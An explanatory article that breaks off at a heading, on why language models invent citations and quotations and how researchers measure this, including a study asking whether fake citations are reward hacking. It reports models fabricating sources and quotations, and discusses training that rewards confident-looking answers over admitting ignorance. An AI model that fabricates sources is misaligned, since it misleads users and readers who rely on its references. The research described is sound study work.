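# Invented quotations and citations from language models under repeated prompting

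## What counts as an invented quotation or citation, and how it is checked

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. When a user asks for sources, these models sometimes cite a paper that doesn't exist or attribute a quotation to someone who never said it. Researchers usually call both errors "hallucination", a term for output that sounds plausible but is false. The term is too loose for measurement because it covers both giving a real paper the wrong year and making up the whole paper. A study's reported hallucination rate can more than double depending on which errors it counts.

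### How a model comes to write a reference

A language model writes in tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones. At each step, the model uses the existing text to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software draws one token at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step. The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit an enormous body of existing text. The model doesn't look anything up in this procedure, so a surname that often appears beside "Smith" in papers about bridges is a likely next token after "Smith and", even if the two never wrote a paper together.

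The random draw also explains why the same question can get different answers. Suppose one surname has a probability of 40% and another 35%. Two runs may well produce different surnames, and each run's title, journal and year will then fit its surname. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens, but experimenters cannot always hold it fixed, because some companies do not let users change it. Resampling means sending the same request again in a new conversation, so that the earlier answer is not part of the model's input.

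A model trained only to predict text just continues the text it is given. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. This stage can also affect whether a model with no good reference to offer supplies one anyway or abstains, meaning that it replies that it does not know or cannot find a source. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, asked each model to fill in a missing reference. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9%. The other 24 models declined less than 3% of the time, and most never did.

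Many chatbots now use retrieval, which means they look up documents, usually by web search, before or while answering. This helps by giving the model text to copy from, but the model still composes its answer token by token, and the documents can themselves be wrong. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, gives the example of Google's AI Overview, which cited a real April Fool's article about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked three models with web search for the bibliographic records of 931 named papers. The models got 92.7% of the details right for famous older papers and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026, which were mostly too new for the models to have learned in training. If the models relied only on search, that gap should be much smaller.

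### The kinds of false attribution

The clearest case of a fabricated citation is a reference to a work that does not exist. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court cases, lists ten items of fabricated case law under *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York lawsuit in which a lawyer used ChatGPT for legal research. A reference to a nonexistent work is fabricated even if it contains real names, journals or dates, and it often contains several. One common pattern pairs a real author with an invented title, so a reader who knows the field recognises the name and sees no reason to check further.

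A corrupted citation refers to a real work but gets some of the details wrong, so a reader can usually still find the work with some effort. One model that Topaz and colleagues tested gave the exact title of a published study on cardiovascular fat tissue but the identifier of a paper on orthodontics. More often, the models got the first author right and invented the coauthors.

A correct reference can still mislead if the work does not say what the writer claims. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* lists seven such misrepresentations of case law in addition to the ten fabrications. Somebody has to read the source to catch these, because comparing titles and dates will not reveal them.

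Most of the quotation examples come from one book, Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, which is about AI and truth. Within days of its publication in May 2026, reporters were asking the people quoted in it whether they recognised their words. According to The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, the technology journalist Kara Swisher "never said" a passage comparing language models to a mirror. The passage is a fabricated quotation, meaning words in quotation marks that the named person or source never produced. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett found that two sentences credited to one of her books do not appear in it. A line from Meredith Broussard, a New York University professor, was genuine but came from a radio interview, not the book Rosenbaum cited. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, later counted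 26 faulty quotations and wrote that AI had "fixed" some of them during editing.

Broussard's case is a misattribution, meaning real words or findings credited to the wrong person or source. Similarly, people usually credit Voltaire with the line about defending to the death someone's right to speak, but the English writer Evelyn Beatrice Hall wrote it in 1906. A model trained on text full of that mistake is likely to repeat it.

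A summary presented in quotation marks is also a fabricated quotation, because quotation marks indicate the speaker's exact words, but it does less damage than attributing to the speaker a view they never held. Rosenbaum's book quotes the philosopher Lee McIntyre in two fragments, one accurate and one that McIntyre did not recognise as his wording, although he told the Times that the ideas were "concordant with my work". He thought the sentence would have been fine without the quotation marks. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) records that the Times made the same error with an AI summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views.

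Researchers do not agree on which of these faults to count. *CiteAudit* (2026), a test for citation checkers, treats a reference as hallucinated if no authoritative record matches all its essential details, which includes many corrupted citations. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, counts a reference only if repeated manual searches fail to find the work and some detail is verifiably made up. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) adds a third class, "potential", for references that software cannot settle and a person should check. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, sorted false citations into 14 types and found that a different checker ranked first when they stopped counting real works with wrong details as hallucinations.

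### How software checks a citation

Citations suit automatic checking because large public indexes of scholarly work exist. A typical program splits a reference into authors, title, journal and year, searches one or more indexes for the closest record, and measures how well the reference matches it. If the match falls below a set threshold, the program classes the reference as invented.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, is a useful case to work through, because the study is large (69,557 citations from ten models) and states its rule. The program searches three indexes, CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, and gives each reference a score from 0 to 100:

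score = 0.6 × title similarity + 0.2 × author overlap + 0.2 × year agreement

Title similarity is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two titles combined. A score of 80 or more makes the reference "confirmed", 65 to 79 makes it "probable", and anything lower makes it "hallucinated". The study's main results use the strict threshold of 80, so "probable" references also count as hallucinated.

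Take a real paper titled "Fatigue of welded joints in bridges", and suppose a model cites the right authors and year but calls it "Fatigue of welded joints under corrosion". (Both titles are made up for illustration.) The titles share four words out of eight, a similarity of 50%. The score is 0.6 × 50 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 70. No such corrosion paper exists, yet the reference passes as "probable". The same arithmetic gives some other odd results, if the year counts as simply right or wrong:

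| Reference | Title | Authors | Year | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented title, half matching a real one | 50 | 100 | 100 | 70 | probable |
| Real title with its subtitle left off, losing half the words | 50 | 100 | 100 | 70 | probable |
| Real title, every author wrong | 100 | 0 | 100 | 80 | confirmed |
| Real title, authors and year all wrong | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 | hallucinated |

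So the score does not distinguish an invented paper from a real one with a shortened title. To estimate how often each occurs, Naser drew 75 references from each class and had another model, GPT-4.1-mini with web search, look for them. All 75 "confirmed" references turned out to be real, as did 71 of the 75 "probable" ones and 8 of the 75 in the lowest class.

The strict rates are higher than the true rate of fabrication because they count some real papers as hallucinated. Naser takes the last figure to mean that these rates are "conservative estimates of true hallucination", which would normally suggest that they are too low, but the paper's section on limitations correctly calls them upper bounds. The "probable" class affects the rates far more than those 8 references do. It makes up 58.3% of everything the strict threshold counts as hallucinated, and nearly all of the references sampled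 from it were real. Applying the sample's proportions to the whole collection lowers the overall rate from about 42% to about 17%. This estimate is rough because it rests on small samples and no person checked the checker's verdicts, but the strict rates clearly include more than invented references.

Topaz and colleagues use a stricter test. Their program compares titles letter by letter, requires a similarity of at least 0.90, and passes every candidate match to a person, who rules out near-matches to a different paper. The welded-joints title would fail this test. They also score the authors, journal and year separately, which lets them identify a real paper cited with invented coauthors. However, their method can misclassify a real paper as fabricated if the model has heavily reworded its title.

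CrossRef, OpenAlex and arXiv each cover only part of the literature, so a real paper is often missing from one of them. When Kim and colleagues let language models search such databases, the models tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing, and they wrongly flagged more than 40% of real references. The 13 checkers in their main comparison wrongly flagged between 4% and 70% of real references. Twelve of these did no such searches, and the other only looked up identifiers. When fabrications are rare, even a fairly good checker is wrong about most of the references it flags. Suppose 20 references in 1,000 are fabricated. A checker that catches 91% of those and wrongly flags 15% of the rest, roughly what Claude Opus 4.7 did, would flag about 165 references, of which about 18 would be fabricated.

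### Why quotations are harder to check

A quotation is easy to check when the whole source is available. *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'* (2026), a study of biblical allusions in fiction, verified its Bible quotations by searching the full King James text for four-word fragments of each. It is harder to check whether a person said something, because there is no equivalent of CrossRef for people's statements. Their words are scattered across interviews, speeches, broadcasts, letters and deleted posts, and much of this material was never transcribed. A reply from Claude printed in The Nation similarly listed speeches, social media and newsletters as much harder to trace than published articles.

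An empty search is weaker evidence of invention for a quotation than for a citation. A journal article that appears in no index, on no publisher's site and in no library catalogue almost certainly does not exist, but a real remark may never have been put online. *QUILL* (2024), a system that helps models choose quotations, looks each one up in a quotation database and scores it 1 for real or 0 for not real. This works for famous lines, but a local candidate's remark at a town meeting could score 0 just because the database doesn't include it.

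Exact matching can also reject real quotations, because editors cut them, transcribers tidy up speech, and translators produce several honest versions of one sentence. A checker therefore has to allow some variation without accepting paraphrases. Asking the speaker, as the Times did, is often the best test, but it has limits. McIntyre qualified the denial with "to my knowledge", a politician may have reasons to disown a real remark, and dead speakers can't be asked.

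The OECD's *Swedish Deputy PM Uses AI-Fabricated Quote in Speech, Issues Public Apology* (2025) records that Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, had to apologise for using an invented quotation in a speech. The person quoted was alive and could object.

### What a rate counts

A fabrication rate is the share of checked items found to be fabricated, so it is hard to interpret without knowing what the items are. For example, a model that invents one reference in ten and lists eight in every answer has a rate of 10% per citation. If the errors are independent, the same model has a rate of 57% per answer, counting every answer that contains at least one invented reference.

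Errors tend to cluster in the same paper, which makes it even harder to convert between rates per paper and rates per citation. An earlier audit by Topaz and colleagues found one surgery paper with 18 fabricated references out of 30, which a per-paper count treats the same as a paper with one. Kim and colleagues cite an audit of the 2025 NeurIPS conference, a leading venue for AI research, which found fabricated citations in 53 of 4,841 accepted papers, or about 1.1%. This figure cannot be compared with a model's rate per citation, because nobody knows how many of those papers had references prepared with a model, or how many fabricated citations authors and reviewers removed before publication.

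The fabrication rate also depends on whether declined requests are counted. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate in the study by Topaz and colleagues, at 10.2% of all responses, but its rate was 21.3% when the requests it declined were excluded. The first figure shows how often a request ends in a false reference, while the second is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a reference they already have.

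Counting smaller units usually makes the results look better. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, 83.6% of individual details were correct, but only 50.9% of records had every detail right. Since 1.8% of details were fabricated, one could accurately report from the same data either that about half the records contained an error or that the models almost never made anything up.

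## Why a request for a source can produce an invented one

Researchers explain invented references in two main ways. One is that the model lacks a suitable reference but was trained on a huge number of reference lists, so it fills in the familiar format with likely names, titles and journals. The other is that developers train and choose models partly on test scores and people's preferences, and an answer that looks supported tends to do better on both than an admission of ignorance.

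Missing knowledge and reward can both lead the same model to invent references, but they have different remedies. If missing knowledge were the only cause, larger models and better search would gradually solve the problem. If reward also matters, a model could keep inventing references when it could have declined, and developers would have to change what they reward.

### Filling in a familiar form

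In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's own doctoral dissertation, which is close to asking for a citation. None of the chatbots searched the web. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title, from Harvard in 2005, and Llama another, from MIT in 2007. The real dissertation dates from 2001 and has none of these titles. All three are plausible for a machine-learning researcher of that period, so the models had apparently learned what such titles look like without learning this one.

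Kalai and colleagues start their explanation with facts that follow no pattern. Spelling has rules, so a model can often spell a word that was rare in its training text. But nothing about a person predicts their birthday, and a paper's subject does little to predict its exact authors or title. A model can learn such facts only from text that states them. For these facts, Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on the error rate of a base model, a model that has had no post-training.

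The limit depends on the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose subject comes up exactly once. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing then implies that about 20% of new birthday questions will concern people whose birthday never appeared at all. The model can only guess at those. In full, the limit is:

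error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, E is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from real frequencies. For birthdays, E is 364. With s at 20% and a billion training examples, the two middle terms each subtract about half a percentage point, leaving a limit of about 18.9% minus δ. The result holds with at least 99% probability. A request for a paper's title has far more than 364 possible wrong answers, so 2/E is close to zero.

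Training on text tends to make δ small, so a base model can't avoid the limit by refusing to answer. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict text badly, since people who write about a birthday usually give the date.

Famous papers appear in thousands of reference lists and obscure ones in very few, so models probably invent references mainly when the real ones are obscure or recent. The inventions probably also vary from run to run, which fits Naser's finding that references a model repeated across runs were far more often real.

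Some theorists argue that the problem has no complete cure. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which introduces a questionnaire on how reliable chatbots seem to their users, cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program that looked up a fixed set of questions in a database, and otherwise answered "I don't know", would never hallucinate. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because Xu's definition counts any departure from the correct answer as hallucination, including "I don't know". The difference between a refusal and an invention matters a great deal to someone who wants a citation. Missing knowledge alone doesn't explain why a post-trained model gives a wrong reference when it could decline.

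### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score tests. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 30% chance of correctly naming a paper's author. Over 100 such questions, it would score about 30 and make about 70 false statements if it always guessed, but score zero if it always answered "I don't know".

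Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the question itself and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then expects p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. "I don't know" always scores zero, so the model should answer only where the expected score below is positive:

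| Chance of being right | No deduction | t = 0.5 (lose 1) | t = 0.75 (lose 3) | t = 0.9 (lose 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(The paper prints a deduction of 2 for t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades answers against a rubric, but even there "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with some false details.

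The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but its connection to citations is indirect. The ten benchmarks mostly cover multiple-choice questions, mathematics, programming and following instructions, and none tests references. The argument explains invented references only if a tendency to guess on those tests carries over to requests for sources. Kalai and colleagues did not test whether changing the scoring would reduce hallucinations.

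Preference training can lead to invented sources more directly. Developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second model (the reward model) to predict which answer people will prefer, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones and that the reward model inherits this bias, so a plausible fabrication can score higher than an honest "I don't know". This seems especially likely with references, because anyone can see at a glance that an answer has five of them, but looking them all up takes a while.

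Kalai and colleagues note, however, that preference training has reduced some kinds of false answer, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Post-training can also teach a model to decline, as Claude Opus 4.8 did for about half of the missing references in the test by Topaz and colleagues.

### How a familiar name can suppress "I don't know"

Interpretability research, which tries to trace the computation inside a model, shows in more detail when a model declines to answer. Researchers break the model's internal activity into "features", patterns that tend to appear with one recognisable concept, such as a particular city or a rhyme. They can then strengthen or weaken a feature and see how the output changes.

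Experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small 2024 model from Anthropic, suggest that it declines to answer questions by default. A group of features that favour "I can't answer that" is active at the start of almost any exchange with a user. If the question names somebody familiar, other features suppress that group and the model answers. For example, Haiku correctly answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball. When it is asked about "Michael Batkin", a made-up name, the suppression doesn't occur and Haiku replies that it does not know.

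A name can be familiar to a model when the particular fact is not. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku wrongly named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. Asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, Haiku declined to name a paper.

When the experimenters then weakened the features for a known name, Haiku stopped crediting Karpathy with the ImageNet paper and answered that it could not confidently name a paper by him. When they weakened the features for an unknown name, Haiku made up a paper by Batson. This is better evidence than a correlation, because changing the recognition signal changed the answer.

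Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Awareness and Hallucinations in Language Models*, identified directions in a model's internal activity that track whether it recognises an entity such as an athlete or a film. By pushing the activity along these directions, they could make the model refuse questions about entities it recognised.

If citation requests generally work like this, partial knowledge is more likely than complete ignorance to produce an invented citation. A model asked about an unknown researcher may decline, while one asked about a famous researcher's minor paper may answer with whatever seems to fit. This would help explain why real authors often appear with invented titles. But the Karpathy example is only one prompt to one small model, and it does not show which part of training caused a familiar name to override the model's default.

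### Testing the two explanations

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tried to separate missing knowledge from reward as possible causes of invented citations. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse at the goal itself. Here the goal is an answer with real support, and the stand-in is an answer that looks supported. Naboulsi publicly registered the predictions and planned analysis before running any model, so that a failed prediction would be visible.

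The study used 900 questions, split equally between US federal case law, academic papers and medicine. A third had well-known real works as answers ("known-real"). Another third had real works with only 2 to 49 citations, which a model is unlikely to have memorised ("obscure-but-real"). The rest asked about works that do not exist ("unanswerable"), and Naboulsi searched several databases to confirm that nothing similar did. A model that only lacks knowledge should treat the obscure and unanswerable questions alike, since it can answer neither. Naboulsi predicted that if reward were responsible, post-training would raise fabrication most steeply on the obscure-but-real questions, where a real source exists and the incentive to supply one is greatest.

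The comparison required models whose developers had published versions from before and after post-training, so Naboulsi chose Tülu 3 in two sizes (8 billion and 70 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (13 billion). Naboulsi used four saved versions, or checkpoints, of each model. The first is the base model. The second has had supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The third has also had preference training, and the fourth is the final release.

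Each of the twelve checkpoints answered every question under four prompts, which gave 43,200 answers:

- the question alone
- the question plus a request for at least two academic citations
- the question plus a statement that uncertainty is better than a wrong citation
- the question plus a request for at least three substantive paragraphs, with no mention of sources

An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation. An answer with no citations counted as honest.

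The study reports most results twice because its checking procedure had a flaw. Software looked up each citation in scholarly and legal databases, and a language model with web search judged those the software could not confirm. Under the registered plan, any citation the software confirmed counted as real. Naboulsi then checked 20 of these by hand and found that 8 were fabricated. The "corrected pipeline" therefore also sent 6,852 of the software-confirmed citations to the language model, while the "registered pipeline" still counted them as real.

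#### Asking for citations

The clearest result comes from changing only the prompt. The table gives the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation on the corrected pipeline. The fifteen-checkpoint rows include three checkpoints that Naboulsi added later, one from the Llama 3.1 family and two from Qwen2.5.

| Checkpoints | Question alone | Citations requested | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
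| Base, from the twelve | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Post-trained, from the twelve | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |
| Base, from the fifteen | 11.9% | 10.1% | −1.8 |
| Post-trained, from the fifteen | 35.2% | 74.9% | +39.8 |

The interaction is the difference between the two changes, and it measures how much more the request affected post-trained models than base models. It is 47.8 points on twelve checkpoints and 41.5 on fifteen. The registered pipeline gives 33.5 and 28.9, so the effect appears with or without the correction, but the correction makes it larger.

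When the prompt asked for citations, the three original base models mostly stopped citing anything. An answer without citations cannot contain a fabricated one, so the fall in their fabrication rates doesn't show that they cited more accurately. The added Qwen2.5 base model behaved much more like a post-trained one. Its fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations, and Naboulsi does not know why.

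The request for three paragraphs tests whether asking for citations leads to more fabrications just because longer answers have more room for errors. It produced fabrications in 45.5% of post-trained models' answers, compared with 73.8% when the prompt asked for citations. The gap is 28.4 points on the corrected pipeline and 12.6 on the registered one, both well above the 5-point minimum Naboulsi had set in advance for attributing the difference to the citation request rather than length.

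Part of the effect comes from the number of citations, because an answer with more citations has more chances to include a fabricated one. In the fifteen-checkpoint analysis, asking for citations multiplied the odds of fabrication 6.75 times as much in post-trained models as in base ones. Holding the number of citations fixed reduced that figure to 2.28.

#### What post-training changed

On the obscure-but-real questions, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final releases. With fifteen checkpoints, it rose from 8.1% to 44.8%. But the registered prediction that fabrication would rise faster on these questions than on known-real ones failed. The odds ratio for the difference was 1.09 per training stage, with a 95% interval from 0.98 to 1.21, which includes 1 (no difference).

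With only twelve checkpoints, the study had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size Naboulsi had registered, so this first null result was weak evidence against that effect. The analysis with fifteen checkpoints had an 83% chance and gave a ratio of 0.93, slightly in the opposite direction. This makes it harder to argue that the study missed a real effect.

Base models seldom cite, so even the large overall rise needs careful interpretation. The next table combines all questions and prompts. Its last column divides the share of answers with a fabricated citation by the share with any citation.

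| Family | Answers with any citation, base and final | Answers with a fabricated citation, base and final | Fabricating share of citing answers, base and final |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 5.3%, 76.3% | 3.3%, 48.9% | 62%, 64% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 21.3%, 80.3% | 9.4%, 52.8% | 44%, 66% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 18.7%, 84.2% | 9.0%, 40.7% | 48%, 48% |

In two of the three families, an answer with citations was about as likely to contain a fabricated one before post-training as after it. Post-training mainly changed how often the models cited. The comparison is rough, since base and final models may have cited in answer to different questions, but it suggests that post-training raises fabrication partly by teaching models to supply references.

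The timing of the rise also counts against a simple reward explanation, because most of it had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, which has no reward model. In OLMo 2, for instance, the share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 3.3% to 34.1% at that stage, then to 49.4% after preference training, and stayed there. Reward could still have played some part earlier if whoever wrote or selected the example answers favoured ones with references.

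#### Would a careless judge reward it?

In another of the four experiments, Naboulsi tested whether a judge that never checks sources would prefer the post-trained answers. The judge was a simple preference model trained on four surface features of citations: their number, whether their format was standard, and whether the authors and venues looked plausible. Given pairs of answers from OLMo 2, it preferred the final release's answer to the base model's 85.8% of the time. It was in effect counting citations, since the figure fell to 51.6% when both answers had the same number, and nearly all of those pairs were ties.

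This makes the reward explanation plausible, since a developer's reward model could easily develop the same bias, but it isn't evidence that any did. Naboulsi's judge was trained on 14,400 Tülu 3 answers, half of them generated after post-training, and the experiment did not measure what human raters prefer.

In the remaining experiment, Naboulsi trained a classifier to separate real from fabricated citations using only the internal activity of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model as it wrote them. Given one citation of each kind from questions it had not been trained on, the classifier would rank them correctly about 89% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on citations. Question difficulty did not explain the result either, because a difficulty measure scored only about 52%. The model therefore contains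 a signal related to fabrication that might be useful for detection, but Naboulsi does not conclude that the model knows a citation is fake.

#### The instruction-following explanation

Naboulsi's answer to the question in the title is "possibly, but not proven". A simpler explanation fits the same data. Post-training teaches models to do what users ask, so when a user asks for two citations and the model has one or none to give, it writes two anyway. This explanation doesn't require a reward for appearing well supported. The three-paragraph prompt rules out length as the full explanation, but not instruction-following, because asking for citations is itself an instruction.

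The known-real questions fit this explanation well. They concerned famous works, yet the average fabrication rate across all twelve checkpoints rose from 16.2% to 44.9% when the prompt asked for citations. One likely reason is that the prompt asked for at least two citations, so a model that could recall the right one still had to find another.

To separate reward from obedience, somebody would have to train otherwise identical models with different rewards and compare their citations. Naboulsi did not do this or test any closed commercial model, so the size of the effect in current chatbots is unknown. The absolute rates are also uncertain. In a sample labelled by one person, the checking procedure caught about 78% of the fabricated citations, and about 22% of the citations it flagged as fabricated were real. The differences between prompts are more reliable than any single percentage, since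 they held on both pipelines and in all three subject areas.

### What rewording a request changes

If a model tries to meet whatever a prompt demands, it should invent fewer sources when the prompt makes "I don't know" an acceptable answer. In Naboulsi's study, adding the sentence about preferring uncertainty cut fabrication from 55.0% to 13.9% on unanswerable questions and from 29.4% to 8.2% on obscure but real ones. Part of the improvement came from models citing less, since the share of answers with any citation also fell, from 67.7% to 31.9%. The models probably left out some real references along with the invented ones.

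Telling a model to be careful may help less if the same prompt sets a quota. Naser instructed ten models from six developers to "only cite papers you are confident exist", and then told them to list at least eight. A model that could recall only five real papers had to break one of the instructions. Naser's audit covered 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI language research. The models listed papers from memory in one task and chose them from a list in the prompt in another. Naser sent each request to each model three times.

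Naser also ran a control in which the models explained the same topics without giving references. A software search found no citations in the 3,030 answers, and Naser concludes that models hallucinate citations because they are asked for them, not because they have an intrinsic tendency to do so. The control cannot support that conclusion, because its prompt told the models not to cite papers or authors. It shows that models follow an instruction to leave references out. The search was also stricter than the one used for the main tasks. It required at least two signs of a formal reference, such as an author with a year and a journal name, so it could have missed a passing mention of a paper.

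A fairer control would ask a question without mentioning sources in the instructions, as the plain version of Naboulsi's questions did. About two-thirds of the answers to that version contained a citation, but the questions were about particular papers and court cases, so they were more likely to lead to citations than ordinary questions.

#### Recent and seminal papers

In the main comparison of wording, Naser asked models either for "the most important and influential papers" on a topic, which Naser calls the seminal framing, or for the key papers behind "the most significant recent advances (2020–2025)". The fabrication rate, by the study's strict definition, was 74.1% for recent papers and 55.0% for seminal ones. All ten models did worse on recent papers, by 12 (GPT-5-mini) to 24 (Llama 4 Scout) percentage points.

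These two figures cannot cover all the citations, because the overall rate, about 42%, does not lie between them. The paper does not identify the subset they cover. The most likely candidate is the task in which models listed papers from memory, because the overall rate also includes papers that models picked from a supplied list, where they had little need to invent any.

This explanation does not account for the number of citations. The reported test statistic and the 19-point gap together imply roughly 23,000, if the two groups were about equal in size, but listing at least eight papers from memory in each of 6,060 answers should have produced about twice as many. Both percentages also count near-matches as fabricated, although most near-matches were real papers in the study's own check. The direction of the difference is therefore much more reliable than either percentage.

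Naser attributes the gap to training data. Seminal papers appear in many documents, while recent ones appear in few or came out after training ended. This is the missing-knowledge explanation, and it fits well here. But the two prompts differ in more than the date, because one asks for influential papers and the other for advances.

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, isolated the effect of a date limit more cleanly. They gave four models 144 academic questions and asked for a paragraph with five references, either from any year or from a limited range of years. The ranges all ended in 2025 and typically spanned five years. With the limit, the share of references that software could confirm as real fell from 38.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o.

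Some of the unconfirmed references were real. The software classified many of them as "unresolved", and when Zhao and colleagues checked 35 of these by hand, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real and the rest remained uncertain. But the share that the software classified as fabricated also rose, from 15.7% to 34.7% for Claude Sonnet and from 28.1% to 45.1% for GPT-4o.

Fewer than 3% of the models' references fell outside the date limit. A model can meet that limit by writing a suitable year, but it can meet the unstated requirement that the paper exist only if it has learned of a real paper from that period. A model that obeys the date limit without knowing such a paper can therefore invent one. A program that checked only the format and the dates would have passed almost all the references.

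Asking for more references did not always lower the share that could be confirmed. When Zhao and colleagues asked for a survey of several approaches with eight references, Claude Sonnet's confirmed share rose to 47.5%, while that of Qwen 2.5, a much weaker model on this task, fell from 9.0% to 2.0%. A broader request may let a model draw on well-known papers from a whole field, which helps only if it has learned enough of them. A separate instruction not to claim access to training documents made little difference. When the researchers combined this instruction with the date limit and the survey format, Claude Sonnet's confirmed share was 10.6% and the other three models' shares were below 1%, though all four still supplied seven or eight references per answer.

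Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, report the same general pattern for some newer systems. They generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot and checked the references against three databases. Prompts with stricter citation requirements produced more "invalid or inconsistent" references, a category broad enough to include both corrupted and fabricated citations. Prompts without those requirements more often led to unsupported claims about ideas, which leave a reader with no reference to look up. With an average of nine documents per system, the study is too small to rank the systems or estimate a rate.

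## What happens when the same request is sent many times

A user who dislikes an answer can send the same request again in a new conversation. Each attempt is another chance to get an invented citation. But comparing the attempts can help expose inventions, because invented details tend to vary between runs while remembered ones tend to recur.

### The chance of at least one fabrication

Let p be the probability that a single answer contains a fabricated citation. The answer is then free of fabrication with probability 1 − p. If k attempts are independent, all of them are free of it with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one fabrication is:

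1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of producing an answer with an invented quotation or citation, the chance of getting at least one such answer is 22.6% in five attempts and 64.2% in twenty. Twenty attempts produce one such answer on average, but some sets of twenty contain several and others none.

The formula applies to one question with one value of p. Published rates are usually averages over many questions, and using an average as p overstates the risk. Suppose a model never fabricates on half the questions and fabricates 10% of the time on the other half, for an average of 5%. After twenty attempts, the chance of at least one fabrication is zero for the first half and 87.8% for the second, or 43.9% overall. The table also includes a model that always fabricates on one question in twenty and never on the rest.

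| How the 5% average arises | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every question at 5% | 5% | 22.6% | 64.2% | 99.4% |
| Half at 0%, half at 10% | 5% | 20.5% | 43.9% | 50.0% |
| One in twenty at 100%, the rest at 0% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The first row shows the highest values possible for a 5% average. Asking each question only once cannot distinguish these three models, because each fabricates in 5% of first answers.

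### Keeping one answer and serving many people

A student might ask a model for a paper supporting a claim that no paper supports. If the model declines 95% of the time and invents a paper 5% of the time, a student who asks once will probably get an honest refusal. If the student keeps asking until a paper appears, it will take twenty attempts on average, and the paper will always be invented. The model still fabricates in only 5% of its answers, but the student keeps only the fabricated one. Readers of the student's essay see that reference and none of the refusals, which were the best evidence that no such paper exists.

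If 10,000 people ask a company's chatbot the same question, and each answer has a 5% probability of containing a fabrication, about 500 people will receive one. Even if the probability is only 0.01%, there is a 63% chance that at least one person will. Testing the question a few times before release gives limited reassurance. Twenty clean answers in a row would still occur 36% of the time at a fabrication rate of 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, such a result rules out only rates above about 14%.

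Two users who compare answers may notice that something is wrong if the model invented a different reference for each of them. If it gave both the same invented reference, comparing answers makes that reference look better supported.

### What temperature changes

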